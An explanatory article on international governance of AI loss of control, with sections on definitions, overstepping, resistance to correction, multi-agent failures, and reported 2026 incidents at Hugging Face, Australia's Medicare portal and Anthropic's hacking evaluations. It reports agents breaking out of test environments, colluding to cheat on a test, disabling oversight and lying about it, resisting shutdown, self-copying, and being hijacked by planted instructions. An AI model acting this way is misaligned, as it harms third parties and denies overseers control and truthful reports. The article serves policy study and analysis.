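# International governance of loss of control and security threats from AI systems that act on their own

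## What is loss of control, and what tools do governments have between them?

The international governance of loss of control consists of the laws, agreements, communication channels and institutions that states use to try to stop AI systems that act on their own from doing serious harm, especially across borders. In the worst case, humans lose control of such systems and cannot regain it. This concern is about as old as computing. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research to which over 100 experts contributed, traces it to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. It was a theoretical concern for decades, but became a practical one too in 2026, when AI agents broke into outside computer systems, including a foreign government's, without being told to.

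### From a goal to a chain of actions

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser, code or other software. It is built around a general-purpose AI model, the same sort that answers questions in a chatbot. Developers add software around the model, known as scaffolding, which gives it a memory, access to the web and a computer to operate. A chatbot stops after replying to a message, but an agent works in a loop until it reaches its goal. *What is agentic AI*, a beginners' guide from freeCodeCamp, describes the loop roughly like this: the agent breaks the goal into steps, and for each step it picks a tool, acts and checks the result, adjusting and retrying if the result is wrong.

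The guide's example is booking a business trip. Suppose a woman tells an agent to get her to Geneva by Monday for under 600 euros. The agent reads her calendar, searches for flights, fills in the airline's form with her card details and looks for a confirmation email. Now suppose the payment fails, so the agent goes to another travel site, opens an account in her name, accepts the terms and buys a ticket that she cannot return. She wanted the trip, but she didn't ask for the account or see the terms. An autonomous AI action is a step like this, which has real effects and which no person directed or approved. Most such steps are harmless, and many are what the user would have chosen, but the system chooses them itself because the person supplies only the goal.

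AI systems can complete increasingly long tasks on their own. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that the best systems succeeded 50% of the time on software tasks that take a person just over two hours. In July, the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published measurements in its *Preliminary Report* showing that the length of task agents can manage had doubled about every 4.6 months since October 2024, compared with every 6.6 months on the longer trend. At the faster pace, it would grow from two hours to a full working day in about nine months.

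### Two accounts of loss of control

Bengio and colleagues reserve the term loss of control for cases where nobody controls a general-purpose AI system (or several of them) any longer, and people could get control back only at enormous cost or not at all. In their glossary, they define control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, including by adjusting or halting it. This strict definition excludes two related problems. They treat the unintended behaviour that today's systems sometimes show as a reliability problem. They also set aside "passive loss of control", in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that human control erodes without any system having resisted it.

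On their account three things have to come together:

1. The systems need the capability to undermine control, for instance by evading monitoring, carrying out long plans and surviving attempts to shut them down.
2. They need a propensity to use it. This could come from misalignment, meaning that a system has goals in conflict with what its developers, users or society intend, or from a person who directs the system to escape control.
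3. They need an environment that gives them the opportunity. An agent with access to cloud computing has openings that a customer-service chatbot lacks.

Governments can most directly control the third, because a law can restrict which systems an agent may access and what it may do in them before anyone has determined what goes on inside the model.

The UN panel does not formally define loss of control. It describes the risk of "losing control of one or more AI agents", which it expects to grow as people grant these systems more agency, and it lists loss of control among the risks of misalignment, alongside bias, deception and flattery of the user. This differs from the definition of Bengio and colleagues in two ways. The panel does not specify how difficult control must be to regain or how permanent the loss must be, so an agent that its operator cannot stop for an afternoon would seem to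 fit the panel's wording but not the stricter definition. And because the panel lists the risk under misalignment, it says little about cases where someone deliberately sets a system loose. UN News (2026) describes the risk even more loosely, saying that more autonomous AI could become harder to monitor and govern.

The choice of definition matters because a treaty or a reporting duty needs a trigger. If an agent breaks into a foreign server and its operator switches it off the same evening, a treaty on loss of control that used the strict definition would not cover the incident. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, reviewed the existing definitions and found the same variation. Some include failures that already occur, while others cover only highly advanced or superintelligent systems. It proposes a scale with three degrees, which it calls deviation,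 bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* also uses a graded scale. At its level 5, control mechanisms are fundamentally compromised and corrective measures no longer work. The institute expects loss of control to emerge gradually. If this is right, governments would have something to watch for before the top of the scale. A scale also lets them attach different duties to different degrees, but somebody has to judge the degree during an incident, probably with poor information.

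All of this differs from misuse, in which a person intends the harm and uses an AI system to cause it. In a United Nations (2026) press release, Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel, warned that, as AI grows more capable, science cannot rule out a catastrophe caused either by an AI system acting unprompted or by a malicious person.

Experts disagree widely about how close loss of control in the strict sense is. Some consider human extinction a plausible outcome, while others think AI systems will never have the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch them in time. In February, Bengio and colleagues judged that systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but at levels too low to cause loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), from August, repeats this judgement but cites the safety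 report for it, so the two should count as one opinion. That opinion also dates quickly. It rested partly on evidence that agents fail on longer tasks, which is the part of its support that the panel's July measurements weaken most.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) points out that regulators have limited resources and may neglect more immediate and measurable harms if they overestimate the risk of loss of control. The paper still supports continued monitoring of the component capabilities. Public bodies already have different priorities. South Korea's AI Safety Institute counts loss of control as part of its job, while its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, concentrates on cybersecurity and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

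### Why the problem crosses borders

Agents act over the internet, so the person who starts one, the server that runs it and the damage it does may be in three different countries. According to a United Nations transcript, Bengio said at the UN panel's launch that action has to be international because AI, and in particular misuse such as cyberattacks, does not stop at borders. Autonomous AI action is, if anything, harder to deal with across borders than misuse. When a criminal attacks from abroad, the victim's government can at least ask another government to find him, but the panel warns that agents can cause loss and harm "without an identifiable human in the loop".

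Models can also be copied across borders, because a trained model is a file of numbers, called its parameters. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. After release the developer cannot recall it, and other people can remove its safeguards by training it further. In the UN panel's comparison of release types, the developer of an open-weight model keeps almost no ability to prevent misuse. Independence from the developer is also a large part of the appeal. A government or hospital that runs its own copy keeps control of its sensitive data, and no foreign company can cut it off. Developers in Europe, the United Arab Emirates, Russia, India, Japan and South Korea have published open-weight models. A model might even copy itself. In one laboratory study that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers presented files to a model as its own code and parameters,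 and the model copied them to new servers. At the time of their report, though, models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computing.

A frontier developer is a company or state body that trains the most capable AI models. There are few of them, largely because training these models takes so much compute, the processing power used to train or run AI. People measure compute either in chips or in floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary calculations a chip performs. The first stage of training a leading model uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

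The UN's AI science panel found that the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, private and public, and China had 15%. These figures leave out smaller clusters and any that their owners keep secret, and they record where the machines are, which may not be where the developer is. Others have described the combined share more broadly. The Next Web (2026), in *UN's first global AI science panel warns...*, put the American and Chinese share of the compute used for leading AI systems at about 90%, and a reporter at the launch extended this to 90% of global AI computing power. A separate count of notable AI models shows a similar concentration. American institutions produced 59 in 2025, Chinese ones 35 and the rest of the world 13, so the two countries account for about 88%. Private firms produced 91% of the total.

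Because frontier AI development is concentrated in the United States and China, an agreement between the two governments would cover most frontier developers and require a far smaller negotiation than climate change does. But neither government has much reason to slow its own companies if it expects the other to continue. The panel describes this as a race to the bottom that coordinated action on shared standards could avoid. Most countries depend on systems that they cannot build, inspect or audit, and 118 of them, mainly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance, so they have almost no say over the risk they share.

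A deal between two governments might also become less effective over time. Bengio and colleagues note that developers can now train a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one and can spread training over several data centres, which both reduce dependence on huge central clusters. The chip supply chain, however, is concentrated. The panel names three companies that each hold 80% or more of the world market at their step: NVIDIA in the United States for chip design, TSMC in East Asia for leading-edge chip production, and ASML in Europe for lithography machines. Some of the leverage over compute therefore lies outside the two leading countries.

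### Six kinds of instrument

An instrument is any tool that states use to govern together. The UN panel counts over 40 types of AI governance instrument, but most operate inside companies, and few have any measure of whether they work. The table lists the six kinds that matter most between states, from the weakest legal force to the strongest.

| Instrument | Example | What it can and cannot compel |
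|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | The UN panel's reports | It compels nobody to act, though it makes it harder for a government to plead ignorance. |
| Voluntary commitment | Safety frameworks that frontier developers publish | Breaking one can cost a company or a government its reputation, but no court can enforce it. |
| Confidence-building measure (a voluntary step that lowers the risk of misunderstanding between rivals) | A hotline between two capitals | It gives each side a quick way to warn or ask, and cannot make the other side answer or tell the truth. |
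| National law with effects abroad | The European Union's AI Act | It can bind foreign companies that want to sell in the market, but it has no hold over foreign governments or over developers that stay away. |
| Binding treaty | The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | It puts a legal duty on the states that join and none on those that stay out. |
| Institution with inspection powers | The International Atomic Energy Agency | It can require members to open sites and records within limits they have accepted, but it cannot force its way in when a state refuses. |

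Legal force is a poor guide to an instrument's usefulness. A hotline could help during an incident, while a treaty takes years to negotiate and binds only the states that agree to it. States also accept weaker instruments because they demand little. At the panel's launch, a journalist asked why it had not recommended an international body to examine models before release. According to the United Nations transcript, Bengio answered that recommendations would politicise the panel's work and damage its ability to supply evidence.

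Most existing tools for frontier AI are still low in the table. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025 and that a few jurisdictions have begun to turn such practices into law, but that most risk management remains voluntary. Developers set their own risk thresholds without external verification, and government experts mainly see the test results that developers choose to share. The UN panel says that assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

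Moving up the table takes political will and something that an inspector can measure. Chips are fairly promising because they are physical objects that come from a handful of suppliers. Human control is much harder to measure. The panel finds that nobody has yet turned human oversight of agents into a measurable requirement, with concrete expectations about when a person must be able to step in, which actions must be reversible and who is accountable. Until somebody does, a treaty could oblige states to keep AI systems under human control, but its inspectors would have no agreed way to tell whether states had complied.

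## How does harm from AI systems acting on their own differ from misuse?

Inspectors should look for different things depending on how the harm comes about. Misuse starts with a person who wants to cause damage, while harm from AI systems acting on their own can start with an ordinary request. This second kind of harm can happen in at least five ways: an agent oversteps its limits to finish a task; a system resists correction or spreads copies of itself; people hand over decisions to AI systems until they cannot take them back; several agents together do something that nobody told any of them to do; or another state mistakes an incident for an attack. A single incident can combine several of these.

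### Overstepping and resisting correction

Overstepping occurs when an AI agent with a legitimate goal meets an obstacle and gets round it by taking a step that its operator would have forbidden. The agent has the tools to do this, and no safeguard blocks their use. The harm is a by-product of the agent's work on the task. In July 2026, for example, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill got out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes these actions as misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks.

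Bengio and colleagues describe two ways training can produce such behaviour. In goal misspecification, developers reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, training on human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but not better at answering correctly. In goal misgeneralisation, a system learns the wrong goal from its training examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Neither mechanism requires hostility, and an operator who notices the problem can usually end it by cutting off the agent's access.

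Resistance is worse because the system also works against attempts to stop it. The theoretical argument for expecting resistance, called instrumental convergence, is that staying switched on, gathering resources and avoiding interference help with almost any goal, so a sufficiently goal-directed system will tend to do all three. Some laboratory evidence supports this. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also reports that, in laboratory tests, AI systems violated their safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

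*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* rated the evidence from 19 studies on eight relevant properties, including strategic deception and self-preservation. For each study, the raters asked whether the test measured the intended property, whether it covered the whole property, and whether the finding would hold outside the laboratory. They rated the evidence "weakly plausible" overall, which is a grade for the evidence, not an estimate of probability. The evidence was broadest for deception. Only two studies covered autonomous replication, and their findings conflicted. None of the 19 studies did well on realism, and this may never improve for the most dangerous properties, because a fully realistic test could itself be dangerous.

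The verdict covers systems available up to mid-2025, so it is already dated. The paper also rates situational awareness, a system's ability to use information about itself and its circumstances, as weakly implausible, whereas Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that models regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests. The disagreement is partly about what to measure, because the paper notes that models may only have memorised facts about themselves. But recognising a test is the ability that matters most for oversight, because if a model can do it, good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

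An AI system that resists control is harder to deal with once it has copied itself, because switching off one machine no longer ends the incident. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) therefore separates containment, which stops the system from operating freely, from threat neutralisation, which removes it. If governments relaxed containment too early, dormant copies on other devices could restart the incident.

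### Active and passive loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) distinguishes active from passive loss of control. In the active kind, AI systems undermine human control, sometimes because someone designed or instructed them to and sometimes without anyone intending it. In the passive kind, people delegate important decisions to systems that are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight, which can happen even if the systems follow instructions.

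Suppose a grid operator lets AI systems balance the country's electricity supply for ten years. They do it well, so the staff check them less. The engineers who could run the grid by hand retire, and new power stations are built around the AI systems' response times. When ministers want to switch the systems off, they can't do so without causing blackouts.

There is evidence for the early steps of this chain. Bengio and colleagues cite a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when correction took extra effort. In a clinical study, doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of working with it. Neither study shows that a society could become unable to reverse a decision. Support for the later steps is mostly theoretical. In their work on gradual disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues (2025)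 argue that economies, cultures and states could each drift away from human preferences as they come to rely less on people.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) go further in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* and define control without reference to AI, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control without any AI system gaining it, because disruption is enough. The definition captures what people care about in the grid example, but it would be far too broad as the trigger for a treaty, since the paper accepts that loss of control in this sense has existed for a long time.

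Researchers disagree on how to classify passive loss of control. Bengio and colleagues leave it out of their main definition. Gruetzemacher classifies deliberate undermining by an AI system as "adversarial" loss of control and overdependence as "accidental", together with agents that interact too fast for people to intervene. Passive loss is awkward for governments because it has no date. Reporting duties apply to incidents, and there may be no incident until somebody tries to take a decision back from an AI system.

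### Agents in groups

Each agent in a group can follow its instructions while the group as a whole does harm. Shen, Zhu and colleagues found that groups of AI agents can be more effective than individual agents but less aligned (*AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*). Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues then investigated why (*Aligning AI Teams*, 2026).

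In their main experiment, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500 and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it couldn't do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27, which brings the average to $1,445 even if everyone else is discharged. The agents were given both goals and had to choose between them. The researchers compared a single agent with a team in which a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents, all running on the same model. They tested both arrangements with five Anthropic models, running each combination about 30 times.

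With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases that the program caught was 59 percentage points lower when a team of agents built it than when a single agent did. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models and 5 points or less for the other two. More capable models did not make worse teams on every task. On a task involving a news recommender, which had to trade readership against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17. So a developer cannot predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of a team on another task.

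The researchers attribute this to diffusion of responsibility, the same effect that makes a bystander in a crowd less likely to help. Agents that each had one part of the program ran the finished program less often, so they found fewer failures. When they did find one, they more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to another agent. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. The difference fell to 4 points once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, discovered harm and tried to fix it. On the recommender task, this explanation held consistently for only one model.

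Peer review and a group chat did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a designated safety lead, an agent that had authority to change any part of the program. All five models came from one company, and one of them also labelled the transcripts. The evidence that the gap exists is stronger than the evidence for what causes it.

In those teams, all the agents worked towards the same goals. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that each serve a different person and draw on a shared resource. This is closer to what happens when agents from different companies or countries interact. They built 77 scenarios in four settings: researchers sharing a computing budget, programmers sharing a release deadline, patients sharing a clinic's calendar, and groups sharing an order or a booking. In each, they compared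 one coordinating agent that served everybody with a team of separate agents, some of which could communicate.

Teams that could communicate did worse than the coordinator in every setting. In the computing budget setting, a coordinator running on Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible result, a team that could communicate 30%, and a silent team 7%. Larger teams tended to stall. As teams running on Claude Sonnet 5 grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while those running on Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually ended with a higher total score, so a developer who looked only at results would have reason to encourage it.

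Different remedies worked in different settings. In the clinic, stricter booking instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. For shared orders and bookings, a technical block helped by making an agent read its messages before committing. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 cases, 73% succeeded with the block, compared with 46% without it.

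These were constructed scenarios, and most of the losses were modest. But Paliskara and colleagues point out that systems that arise without central design may not have a team lead. This is normally the case across borders. No safety lead has authority over both an American company's agent and a Chinese company's agent in the same market. The nearest substitute would be common rules built into the platforms where the agents interact.

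Speed adds to the difficulty. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) notes that current institutions assume human-speed oversight is sufficient. Gruetzemacher describes an extreme case in which agents compete for a resource such as electricity or financial liquidity and exhaust it before people can intervene.

### An incident that looks like an attack

The victim of an intrusion often can't tell who or what is behind it. Hugging Face reported the July break-in to the FBI without knowing who or what had carried it out, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026). OpenAI later explained what had happened, and the matter stayed between two companies in one country.

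The same kind of incident could escalate between rival states. For example, an agent might enter a defence ministry's network while looking for data. The ministry might trace the traffic to servers in a rival country, mistake it for espionage or preparation for war, and retaliate before the agent's operator had noticed anything. Most of the damage would then come from the retaliation. An honest explanation might not help much, because a government that had ordered the intrusion would also say that its agent had acted on its own. There would be even less time to explain if either side had automated its response, for instance with autonomous weapon systems.

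Efforts to stop a runaway system could cause the same confusion. Gruetzemacher notes that containing such a system may require international coordination or unilateral violations of other countries' sovereignty. A government that disabled foreign servers to stop a spreading system would look much like an attacker to the country hosting them.

### Five tests

Unlike misuse, AI systems acting on their own can cause harm without any person wanting it, and this changes most of what a government can do about it.

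| Test | Misuse | Autonomous AI action |
|---|---|---|
| Who intends the harm? | The person using the system | No person, although people chose the goal, the tools and the safeguards |
| Whom can deterrence reach? | The user, if he expects to be caught | The developer and the operator, before they release or start the system |
| What must monitoring look for? | Dangerous requests and suspicious customers | The system's own conduct, such as access beyond the task, concealment or copying |
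| Whom does an investigation lead to? | The user, through accounts, payments and messages | The operator and the developer, sometimes several companies, and possibly no culprit |
| What stops the harm? | Refusing the request, closing the account or arresting the user | Cutting off the system's tools and compute, and finding any copies |

Deterrence works on someone who can weigh a penalty. Gruetzemacher suggests that it might also work on an adversarial AI system, because good defences would make a takeover harder to plan. This assumes that the system would calculate its chances and give up if they were poor, which would be risky to rely on. It is safer to aim deterrence at the company that decides how much freedom an agent gets.

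Monitoring AI systems that act on their own has more in common with policing than the table shows. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) adapts the idea from criminology that harm arises when a motive, a capability and an absence of control come together. For AI, these become misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and monitoring evasion. Capability tests are relevant to both misuse and harm from AI systems acting on their own, since a model that can persuade people or copy itself is also useful to a criminal. Screening for dangerous requests does not do the job of motive and evasion tests, because the user may have asked for nothing unusual.

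Investigators of misuse try to establish what the suspect knew and wanted. After the July incident, people asked similar questions about a model. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) includes the question "How did it rationalize its behavior?" The evidence for an answer is mostly in the operator's logs, so a foreign investigator would depend on the company's cooperation. Several companies may also be involved. Anita Srinivasan (2026) describes systems in which a primary agent splits up a request and passes the parts to agents that other companies built, and argues that emerging liability rules are still written as if only one agent were involved.

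How to stop the harm also depends on the kind of autonomous action. For accidental loss of control, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers, which are automatic interventions prepared in advance, like the trading halts that interrupt a stock-market crash. For adversarial loss of control, he recommends escalating measures that people authorise step by step, because the system may adapt to each one. Neither approach suits passive loss of control well, because switching a system off is of little use once society depends on it. The remedy has to come earlier, by maintaining human skills and working alternatives to the system.

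### Mixed cases

Many real incidents will involve both misuse and an AI system acting on its own. Suppose a man downloads an open-weight model, removes its safeguards and sets it running as an agent with instructions to make money. He expects it to commit some petty fraud. Weeks later the agent takes over computers at a hospital abroad to get more processing power, and he can't find all the places where it is running.

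He intended the fraud but not the damage to the hospital. The threat of prison could have deterred him from releasing the agent, but arresting him afterwards would not switch it off. The model's developer could not watch for either the fraud or the takeover, because it cannot see copies running on other people's machines. Investigators might well find the man, but he might be unable to tell them what the agent will do next. It seems most useful to treat the case as misuse up to the release and as autonomous action after it. Police can deal with the man while technical teams, probably in several countries, deal with the agent.

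Whether this is also loss of control depends on how hard it is to stop the agent, not on the man's intentions. Some people might seek loss of control. Bengio and colleagues mention as possible motives malice, a belief that less human control would be desirable, and ethical objections to restricting AI systems, which could become more common as people grow attached to them.

Hijacking is misuse that can look like autonomous action to the agent's owner and the victim. An attacker hides instructions in a document or a piece of code, and somebody else's agent reads and follows them. The UN panel reports that such attacks on widely used coding agents succeeded in up to 84% of attempts. Hijacking counts as misuse because a person intended the harm, but only good records of what the agent read will show that. A government could exploit the same ambiguity by ordering an intrusion and blaming it on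 a malfunctioning agent.

The July incident is mixed in a different way. OpenAI's staff wanted the models to attempt hacking in a test and had reduced the models' safeguards, but they did not direct an attack on a real company. Human decisions made the harm possible, though nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted it.

### Is it only negligence?

Critics of OpenAI have argued that those human decisions fully explain the incident. In the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, says that basic engineering practices could have prevented it. She argues that talk of autonomy or intent lets OpenAI escape responsibility while making its models look extremely powerful. A commentary in Lawfare similarly complains that the company's "apology doubles as an advertisement".

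This objection is strong on the question of blame. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert interviewed for Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa*, points out that liability under hacking law depends on whether somebody *knowingly* hacked a website. If the model did it, a prosecutor may have nobody to charge, and negligence becomes the more promising route. Accepting autonomy as an excuse would also be perverse, because developers could then reduce their liability by supervising their agents less. Calling a step autonomous should therefore not reduce anyone's responsibility. Which state is responsible under international law is a separate question.

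The category requires only that no person directed or approved the harmful step, not that the AI system has intentions. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, argue that ordinary malfunctions could trigger loss of control even if developers had solved misalignment. Some of the tools for dealing with loss of control come from established engineering. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), for example, applies a hazard analysis method from safety-critical industries.

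But product safety relies on conditions that AI agents may not meet. Unlike a faulty brake, a model might perform better in a test because it recognises that it is being tested. Manufacturers can gain some confidence in a machine by checking its components, but Srinivasan and colleagues found that agents which behave well alone can behave worse in a team. Carmakers can recall defective cars, but nobody can recall an AI model whose weights have been released. Negligence also presupposes a standard of care that would have been enough to prevent the harm. According to the UN panel, there are no scientific guarantees that agents will not violate their instructions, so even a careful developer cannot promise that they won't.

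When an agent escapes from a badly built test environment, "negligence" probably describes the problem adequately, and better engineering might fix it. The case for a separate category rests on the other kinds of harm. If copies of a system are spreading through several countries, or a government believes that it is under attack, a finding that a company was careless may settle who pays, but it comes too late to stop the damage.

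## What has happened when AI systems went beyond their instructions?

In May 2026, METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models for dangerous behaviour, published a review of AI agents used internally at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The Decoder reports that the review documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately went against their users' intentions, for instance by escaping from a test environment or covering their tracks. By then, Anthropic's models had also broken into other organisations' systems, in January and April, but the company did not find out until July and August.

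### Hugging Face

The July break-in came to light because Hugging Face, the victim, detected it. *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which the company published on 16 July, described an intrusion that an autonomous agent system had carried out from start to finish. Hugging Face had shut the agents out three days earlier without knowing whose model it was dealing with. The intruding models were running with reduced safeguards, but when the company's staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, those models' full safeguards blocked the requests because they contained attack data. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from a Chinese developer.

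The agents took about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. The company found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets its users download.

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's article *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The models had broken in to look for a way to pass their hacking test. OpenAI said in its August account that most of the agents already had the answers before the break-in. They had read online how the test was normally scored and concluded that answers obtained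 by cheating would not count. OpenAI's version of the scoring did not check for cheating, so the break-in gained them nothing.

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour under an agreement with OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI meant to work separately, helped each other cheat through an unapproved message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. One agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, but carried on after another agent posted permission. Others refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. The investigators read about 1,300 transcripts and took no payment. But the agreement did not cover the extent of the breach or the quality of OpenAI's safeguards,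 so the public mostly has to rely on the company for information about both.

By OpenAI's own account, the company began to halt its tests about seven weeks after an internal team first noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. An alert led staff to the message board again on 27 June, but they decided that the test could continue. In early July the agents overloaded a shared internal service. The security team rebuilt the service, which incidentally wiped the board, and testing resumed. Agents had a new board running by 8 July. The company began to halt the tests only after another alert on 19 July, and it connected the activity with Hugging Face the next day.

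OpenAI restricted access to the model mainly responsible and paused part of its training. It also now requires staff to pause any activity that triggers one of the most severe alerts, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company.

### Australia's Medicare portal

About three weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the model's task was to research medical spending, not to complete a hacking test. However, it was an internal model without the safeguards of a public one. It turned to the Medicare portal after failing to get non-public data from another Australian agency.

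OpenAI found the case in a retrospective review of billions of runs and had documented it internally by 12 August. On 10 September it wrote to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the intrusion to 18 June, as EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). That was 84 days before OpenAI wrote to the agency, or 83 days in Australian time, because the intrusion happened there early on 19 June.

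The warning then moved slowly through the government. OpenAI had emailed it to an address where members of the public report security flaws, and nobody at Services Australia noticed it for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The news reached the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after the email. These details come from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November, after a senator asked for them.

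Albanese made the incident public on 24 September and described it in a speech at the United Nations. Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* that he also complained to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about the late disclosure, and that the breach may extend to three other government systems. Albanese said that, at that stage, the government did not believe the model had accessed personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026), and OpenAI's review found no evidence that it had.

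Albanese alleged that the model had also written files to an internal server. OpenAI publicly acknowledged only that the model had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, as Novaknown noted in *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026). But in its email of 10 September, which ABC News later obtained, OpenAI had told Services Australia that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, and had created a small test file on the server and read it back. OpenAI had therefore privately conceded at least part of the allegation two weeks before Albanese made it. In the same email, OpenAI reported no sign that the model had deleted data or set up lasting access.

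The government responded with a taskforce and a rapid review by its agencies, and the case has strengthened its argument for dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027.

### Anthropic's four cases and two outside evaluations

OpenAI's announcement in July prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search through about 141,000 runs, which began on 23 July and turned up three incidents by the next day. The company told the affected organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. Neither of the two organisations it initially reached had noticed anything.

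All three incidents happened in hacking exercises that Irregular, an outside testing company, had built. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The consequences differed:

- Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from a real company that happened to share its name with the exercise's fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data.
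- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems installed, and through one of them it got into a security company's infrastructure.
- An unreleased research model compromised a third company, then stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

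Anthropic also revised its explanation of the cause. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because the models kept writing that the systems they were attacking were simulated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, withdraws that judgement and concludes that the models' reasoning was biased towards continuing the task. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model became more willing to acknowledge possible harm but kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. This makes such incidents harder to attribute to negligence alone. Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented them, but isolation would not have changed how the model behaved once it got out. The company has also agreed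 to an independent investigation by METR, with access to transcripts and staff.

On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed incidents in two outside evaluations. In one, its model was running in Irregular's test environment and broke into a real website, again because of a mistaken internet connection and a coincidence of names. Irregular told OpenAI about the incident on 29 July, two days after Anthropic had alerted Irregular to its own cases. Irregular had found no effects beyond the site's own data.

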